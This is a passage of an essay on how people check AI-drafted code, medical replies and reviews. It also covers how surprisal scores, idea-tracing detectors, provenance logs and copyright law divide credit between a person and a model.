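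A short look can also be a real check. Programmers in *Grounded Copilot* (2022) validated suggestions by "pattern matching", for instance by looking for the control structures they expected. Someone who already knows what the code should look like may need only a moment to see that a suggestion is wrong.

People can also look straight at something without noticing it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched chest scans for small lumps called nodules. Researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times larger than the average nodule. The radiologists spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, but 20 of them didn't report it, including 12 who had looked directly at it.

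Another difficulty is deciding when to start and stop measuring checking time. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), 21 programmers used Copilot and then labelled recordings of their own sessions. They often accepted a suggestion to examine later, for example to see where the next lines led. For these suggestions, the average checking time was 3.25 seconds up to acceptance and 15.21 seconds with later checks included. The programmers accepted nearly all the suggestions they had put off checking but later edited 53% of them, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. For code, it therefore makes more sense to ask whether someone checked a suggestion before committing it than whether they checked it before pressing Tab to accept it.

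The time measurements for patient replies have a similar problem. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* reports a 21.8% increase in reading time with AI drafts, defining reading time as the time between selecting the patient's message and starting a reply. This included reading the message, reading the draft and anything else the physician did before starting the reply. If a physician clicked to use the draft and then checked it, the checking counted as reply time. The increase could mean that physicians examined the drafts carefully or just that they had more text to read.

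Eye tracking can remove part of this uncertainty by showing where someone is looking. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), 32 software practitioners reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. They fixed their eyes on the labelled code for up to 60% longer, but the distance their eyes jumped between fixations, which the researchers used as a sign of thoroughness, hardly changed. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't score whether participants found them, so the extra time could reflect suspicion of AI without helping reviewers catch more faults.

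### Checks that make people less accurate

Even a deliberate check can lead someone to accept a wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. The physicians then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that cites medical sources, and judged whether each source supported it before they could change their own answer. The errors were CORA's own, not planted by the researchers.

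In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physician kept her correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where she thought none of the sources supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where she thought at least one did. The numbers are small, but the difference is very large. The physicians had looked at the evidence, and it had misled them.

The same check helped when CORA was right and the physician was wrong. Physicians switched to the correct answer in 77% of the cases where they saw support and in 34% of the cases where they didn't. Overall, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

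### Relying on a good system without checking

Evers might reply that nobody redoes a calculator's sums by hand. If a system is reliable enough, she could sensibly decide once to trust it and spend her time on something more useful than checking each draft.

Guo and colleagues' framework gives this reply some formal support. Its "rational baseline" is the best result a person can get by either always following the AI or always using their own judgment. Human-AI teams often do worse than the AI alone, so always following the AI would sometimes beat deciding case by case.

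In Chanda and colleagues' study, for example, the published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians were right in 521 on their own and 608 with CORA's help, after examining the sources. If they had copied every answer unread, they would have made 36 fewer mistakes. If they had always told CORA's right answers from its wrong ones, they could have been right in 692. Checking could therefore have beaten blind acceptance, but the physicians weren't good enough at it.

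This doesn't justify accepting suggestions without checking them in general. On open-ended questions based on recent case reports, a version of CORA that used Llama 4, a model from the same family as the one in the physicians' test, scored only 62.2%. The formats are too different to compare the scores directly, but a physician who knew only the 87.5% figure could easily trust the system too much on unfamiliar cases. Accuracy also gives a missed rash the same weight as a missed cancer, which matters far more.

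AI advice can do more harm than good. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with AI advice in 560 cases. They switched to the AI's side of an important threshold in 67 cases, giving up a correct judgment in 38 and correcting a mistake in 29. The rate of harmful switches was about 7% with or without time pressure.

To decide whether to check, Evers would need at least four numbers. Let *p* be the share of drafts that are bad, *d* the chance that her check catches a bad one, *L* the cost of sending one and *c* the cost of checking a draft. If we ignore good drafts that she might reject by mistake, checking is worthwhile when:

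*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a check takes one minute and catches half of all errors. If an error takes two hours to fix, checking saves time on average only if more than one draft in 60 contains an error. If it takes 200 hours, checking saves time if more than one draft in 6,000 does. Someone could therefore sensibly accept appointment reminders without reading them while checking every dose, even if the system is equally reliable at both.

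The error rate has to be estimated from drafts like the ones she receives, and her hospital could do this by having experts examine a random sample. Her acceptance rate can't be used because she accepts bad drafts along with good ones. If the experts find no errors in 300 drafts, the true rate is probably below 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. But this assumes that they catch every error. If they caught only a third, like the average physician in Biro and colleagues' test, finding none in 300 drafts would rule out only rates above about 3%. For rare but fatal errors, even a much larger sample might not be reassuring enough.

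If the evidence is good, Evers has made a sensible decision to let the system determine what the replies say. The defence shows that she was right to transfer that authority, not that she kept it. The defence also depends on her finding out if the system gets worse. If the hospital replaces the model overnight and she goes on sending drafts unread, the old error rate no longer gives her a reason to trust them.

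## Scores that divide a text between person and machine

A teacher or publisher who receives a finished text can't withhold drafts or plant errors, because both are done while people are working. They would prefer a number calculated from the text alone, or from the text and its prompt. One research team has proposed a score that divides a text's information between the person and the model. Another team tries to trace each idea to its source.

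### How much of a text the prompt explains

A language model gives a probability to every word that could come next. Surprisal measures how unexpected a text is to the model. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability, so a word the model was certain of scores 0 and a word with a one-in-20 chance scores about 3. Adding up the words gives the surprisal of the whole text. (Models actually work with pieces of words, but the principle is the same.)

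Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, calculate the surprisal of a text *y* twice, once without the person's prompt *x* and once with it:

Human contribution = 1 − *I*(*y*|*x*) / *I*(*y*)

Here *I*(*y*) is the surprisal of the text without the prompt and *I*(*y*|*x*) is its surprisal with the prompt. If a text has 100 units of surprisal without the prompt and 40 with it, the score is 0.6, because the prompt removes 60% of the surprisal. The score is high when the prompt contains a complete draft, which makes most of the polished version easy to predict, and much lower when the prompt only names a subject.

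A score based on surprisal has an advantage over machine share. Machine share was 100% for both of the two developers who asked an agent to add late fees, although one specified the rules and the other typed three words. A surprisal score would probably be higher for the first developer, because her instructions make the code easier to predict. However, Xie and colleagues didn't test the score on code.

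The researchers tested 2,000 each of research abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems. Language models wrote new versions from the full text, a summary, the title or, except for poems, only the subject. The scores generally decreased in that order. Three people also compared 1,500 pairs of examples and judged which example in each pair showed more human contribution. The majority's choice matched the score in 95.93% of pairs.

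That figure probably overstates agreement on close cases, because the researchers included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and most disagreements involved gaps below 0.2. The instructions also told the annotators that human contribution meant the information in the person's input relative to the total information in the output. Their answers therefore support the claim that the score tracks information, but they can't show that information is the right thing to count. Xie and colleagues warn against equating information with creativity or originality, and say the score is not a judgment about authorship.

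The score also doesn't count anything a person does after the model finishes writing. Dahl, who checks her drafts, and Evers, who sends them unread, would get the same score for the same reply. It is also unclear what counts as human input in their case, since hospital software builds the prompt from the patient's message and record. If the whole prompt counts, a draft could score well even though the clinician typed nothing. If only her own typing counts, every unedited draft scores zero, however carefully she checked it.

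### Eight random codes

Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, tested whether people could raise the score without contributing anything of substance. They asked models to write a news article from its title and to include eight random details word for word, such as the code "PX-7A9-A11". The details had nothing to do with the story. These are the average scores for one model, Llama-3.1-8B:

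| What the person supplied | What the evaluator saw | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A full draft to polish | The whole prompt | 0.85 |
| A summary | The whole prompt | 0.71 |
| A title | The whole prompt | 0.54 |
| A subject | The whole prompt | 0.49 |
| A title and eight random codes | The whole prompt | 0.75 |
| A title and eight random codes | The prompt without the codes | 0.23 |

The first four rows are averages over 30 news items, and the last two are averages over 300. A plain title averaged 0.55 on those 300 items. A title with meaningless codes scored higher than a summary of the article's key ideas.

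The last two rows cover the same articles. The difference between their scores matters because a company that runs a model may have the complete prompt, while a teacher or auditor may see only part of it. With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the articles averaged 0.85 with the whole prompt and 0.15 without the codes. An evaluator with the whole prompt would have called them mostly human, while one without the codes would have called them mostly machine-made.

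In a stricter test, Amin and colleagues added a line of eight codes to the end of finished articles and scored each result three times. The evaluating model's prompt contained the same codes, no codes or different codes in the same format. Although the text never changed, including the matching codes in the prompt raised the average score by 32 to 51 points out of 100 compared with no codes, depending on the model. The score rose in all 2,100 combinations of seven models and 300 articles.

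For Llama-3.1-8B, the value rose from 0.17 to 0.68. Different codes in the same format accounted for 0.25 of that 0.51 increase, because they made the line's layout easier to predict. The exact match accounted for the other 0.26.

The reason is that the score is a weighted average of the scores of a text's parts, and each part's weight is its share of the total surprisal. Suppose the body of an article has 400 units and the prompt reduces them to 240, so the body alone scores 0.40. A line of codes has another 100 units, which the prompt reduces to 5, so the line alone scores 0.95. The body has four fifths of the surprisal and the codes have one fifth:

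0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51

The codes raised the score by 11 points. A model can't predict random strings, so their surprisal is high at first, but nearly all of it disappears once the model can copy them from the prompt.

The same thing can happen with sensible text. Suppose a clinician tells a model to ask Anna to come in today and to include the clinic's phone number. If, without that instruction, the model would have had a one-in-20 chance of asking her to come in, that decision has about 3 units of surprisal. Each digit of a number the model can't guess has 2.3 units, so a ten-digit phone number has 23 and counts nearly eight times as much as the medical decision. Acceptance rates depend on premise 4, that accepted units matter equally. Weighting by rarity drops that assumption, but rarity is no better a guide to what matters.

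The weighted average also explains why adding codes raises a score only if the codes alone score higher than the rest of the text. Polished drafts, which already averaged 0.85, gained nothing. For three of the seven models, articles with the added line scored lower than the original articles even when the evaluator saw the codes.

Xie and colleagues had tried to game their own score by telling models to use rare words or to mimic human writing, and found it robust. But unlike the codes, those instructions added no new information to the prompt. One could reply that the score should count the codes because the person supplied them. Amin and colleagues grant this, but point out that the most valuable contribution would then be text that is hard to guess and easy to copy. That seems a decisive objection to using the score for a news story, though they acknowledge that in a laboratory protocol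 an identifier may be exactly what the person needed to contribute.

A second version of the score, used when the prompt is unavailable, is even easier to inflate. It assumes that a suitable prompt would have reduced the average surprisal to a fixed level, about 0.55 units per word piece for Llama-3, and treats anything above that level as the person's minimum contribution. A text averaging 1.1 units scores 0.5, while random characters, at about six units, score over 0.9. The measure therefore credits a person with a larger contribution for typing at random than for writing plainly. Adding eight codes raised this estimate from 0.36 to 0.68.

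Amin and colleagues studied only English news articles and scientific abstracts. Each model scored its own writing, which may have made the scores unusually sensitive to exact strings. The codes are also easy to notice, and subtler tricks had little effect in small trials, where requiring two rare words raised the score by about 3 points. The experiments show that a high score is poor evidence of a substantial contribution, but not that people could easily cheat unnoticed.

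### Who wrote the prompt

A better formula might ignore random codes. Amin and colleagues also describe a problem that no formula using only the prompt and the finished text can solve.

Suppose two people submit the same prompt and get the same article. The first worked out the article's claims herself. The second had another model write both the claims and the prompt, then pasted them in. Any method that uses only the prompt and the article must give both people the same score. If the first person's true contribution is 0.8 and the second's is 0, a score of 0.4 is wrong by 0.4 for each, and any other score is further off for one of them. In general, the method's largest error is at least half the difference between the two true contributions.

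Even a more capable model could learn only which of the two histories is more common, not which one took place. This can still be enough to estimate averages. If a university knew that nearly all its students wrote their own prompts, it could estimate their average contribution fairly well, but it couldn't use that estimate to accuse one student.

A score that counts the whole prompt as human input overstates the person's contribution even when nobody is cheating, because ordinary prompts contain templates, retrieved documents and text from earlier AI answers.

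### Tracing ideas instead of words

Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, try to identify who supplied the idea in a sentence, regardless of who wrote the words. They studied peer reviews, where a reviewer may find a flaw herself and ask a model only to improve her wording, or may let the model find the flaw.

The team collected 12,660 human reviews of 4,057 papers, nearly all from before 2022, when reviewers were unlikely to have had AI help. Three language models then paraphrased the reviews, expanded a few of the human criticisms into full reviews, or wrote reviews from the paper alone. For the paraphrased and expanded reviews, GPT-4o labelled each sentence "human", "hybrid" or "AI", depending on whether its point followed fully, partly or not at all from what the human had supplied.

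When GPT-4o did the paraphrasing, 90.6% of the sentences were labelled human. When it expanded a few criticisms, 26.8% were labelled human and 68.8% hybrid. A detector of machine-written text could classify both sets as AI writing, which would hide this difference.

Zou and colleagues then trained a detector to predict the labels from the paper and the review, without the reviewer's original notes. They report F1, which combines precision and recall in the same way as the content score for patient replies. Much of the detector's apparent success at tracing ideas came from recognising writing styles. It scored 92% to 94% on the original sentences, but only 66% to 68% after GPT-4o rewrote the AI-written sentences as short, plain statements. Without the training step meant to suppress cues of style, the score on GPT-4o's reviews fell from 91% to 58%.

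Even the lower figures may be too high, because the team left the human-written sentences unchanged and style could still reveal some of them. The detector also relied heavily on neighbouring sentences. When the researchers replaced these with sentences from an unrelated review that had a different label, its score dropped from 92% to 32%. In real reviews, it reached only 53% on sentences whose two neighbours had different labels, so it was least reliable where human and AI ideas alternate, which is where readers would most need it.

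The most informative result is that 83% of the AI's points were either generic to the field or already stated in the paper, compared with 40% of the human points. Humans drew on outside knowledge or their own experience in 57% of cases, and the AI in 14%. GPT-4o assigned these categories too, so the exact percentages depend on its judgment. The pattern is also only a tendency, since a person can think of a generic criticism herself and the detector cannot identify it as hers.

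Knowing who had an idea would still not show who decided to use it. A reviewer might check an AI's criticism against the paper and keep it because it is correct, or she might paste it in unread. The idea is labeled as the AI's in both cases, but in the first the reviewer has also judged for herself that the paper has this flaw.

### What a record of the process adds

A provenance record is a log of who or what supplied each part of a text and when. The tool that attributed committed lines of code to agents or people produces one. Amin and colleagues recommend such records because they can distinguish between histories that look the same from the outside. A record would show that a model had written the second person's prompt only if it covered her earlier conversation, and a log kept by one program normally doesn't include text that someone pasted from another.

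Even a complete log needs interpretation. *Who Shaped What?* (Sahni, Dierk and colleagues, 2026) compared a log with people's own views of what they had contributed. Twenty participants each edited two photographs with an AI tool. For one, they chose every change themselves and the AI carried it out. For the other, the AI also suggested changes, which they could accept, reject or redirect. They rated their part in the creative decisions from 1 (the AI made them all) to 7. Fourteen people rated themselves lower when the AI made suggestions, four rated themselves higher and two gave the same rating.

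The participants then circled the parts of the second image that they considered their own, the AI's or shared. They saw a heat map based on the log only after doing this. For each region, the software had added up chat messages, previews, requests for similar options, rejections and acceptances, then ranked the regions. It automatically gave the highest rank to changes that participants had started themselves by painting over an area and describing what they wanted.

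One participant had asked for cement and wreckage to make a scene look apocalyptic. The map marked the area as strongly human, and the participant agreed that it showed where they had acted. But the AI had determined what the cement looked like, and the participant said "that's not something I would exactly picture". They still thought the contribution was more shared than the map suggested.

Another participant had argued with the AI at length about a road, then given up ("you win") and accepted a version they didn't want. They considered the road mostly the AI's work, but under a count of interactions, all that effort would be evidence of human control. This person is more like the voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model, accepting a poor result because the alternative, more rounds of correction, had become worse. A different participant, whose log could look much the same, saw repeated corrections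 as proof of having done "the heavy lifting".

People's own accounts aren't a reliable standard either. One participant credited the AI with some buildings, then changed their mind after reading the log and remembering specific instructions they had given. The interviews about opinionated writing assistants also showed that people can feel in charge while an assistant supplies their topics. A log can help correct people's memories of what they did, but it doesn't show how much each action should count.

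The study's design probably added to the disagreement. The researchers described the map's colours as showing human and AI creative effort, although the map measured only activity, and they chose to give some edits the top rank automatically. The two photographs also came with different goals, so the drop in ratings may not have come from the suggestions alone. A better map might have prompted fewer objections, but it would still have had to combine the request for cement and the look of the cement into one colour.

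In *Nobody Did This*, a proposal for a research workshop, Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues (2026) argue that a log cannot show whether the person or the AI came up with a way of framing a problem, or whether the person could defend it if challenged. Someone who prompted, reviewed and accepted a text has what the researchers call procedural ownership, but may not be its author in any deeper sense. They planned to give participants a report, its drafts and a full log, and ask who had the central idea. They predicted that the log would give no definitive answer, but they also designed the materials, so the exercise would illustrate their argument rather than test it.

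Their point about defending a text suggests a useful supplement to logs. A hospital could ask a clinician why she recommended seven days of treatment instead of five. Having no answer would be a bad sign, but a good answer wouldn't prove that she had thought of it before accepting the draft.

### Authorship and decision authority

A related question arises in copyright law, since someone who merely accepts a machine's output may want to own it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) concludes that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone don't give users enough control over the output to count as its authors. Users can still own any of their text or images that remain visible in the output, along with their creative changes to it and creative arrangements of it.

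The Office starts from the rule that copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself, and it treats prompts as instructions that mostly convey ideas. To illustrate this, it prompted an image generator for a cat with glasses, in a robe, reading a Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The picture included the glasses and pipe but not the detailed wood that was also in the prompt. The system determined the cat's breed, pose and expression, and added a human hand to hold the newspaper. Running the same prompt again produced a very different cat.

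Some respondents to the Office's consultation argued that a user who keeps revising a prompt until the result is right resembles a painter who keeps adding paint. The Authors Guild compared it to spinning a roulette wheel until a good number comes up. The Office sided with the Guild. In its view, even after many revisions, the result reflects "the user's acceptance of the AI system's interpretation, rather than authorship". The effort spent on revising makes no difference under copyright law.

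The roulette comparison understates the control of users whose revisions respond to what went wrong the last time, because a roulette player can't correct the wheel. But the Office's main point is about the degree of control, and the Office accepts that future systems might give users enough. Its conclusion therefore depends partly on how well systems followed instructions in January 2025.

For a poem, the Office's reasoning nearly supports premise 2, that the system decided whatever it supplied and the person accepted, because choosing the words is most of what there is to decide. In other kinds of writing, a person can make the decisions without being the author of the text. If a clinician tells a model to write to Anna that she should double her dose and wait a week, the clinician has made both medical decisions. By the Office's reasoning, the clinician has still supplied only ideas and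 doesn't own the wording.

The reverse can happen too. When an applicant's credit score is too low, a bank employee may write the refusal letter entirely in her own words. But if her bank always follows the score, she did not decide to refuse the loan.
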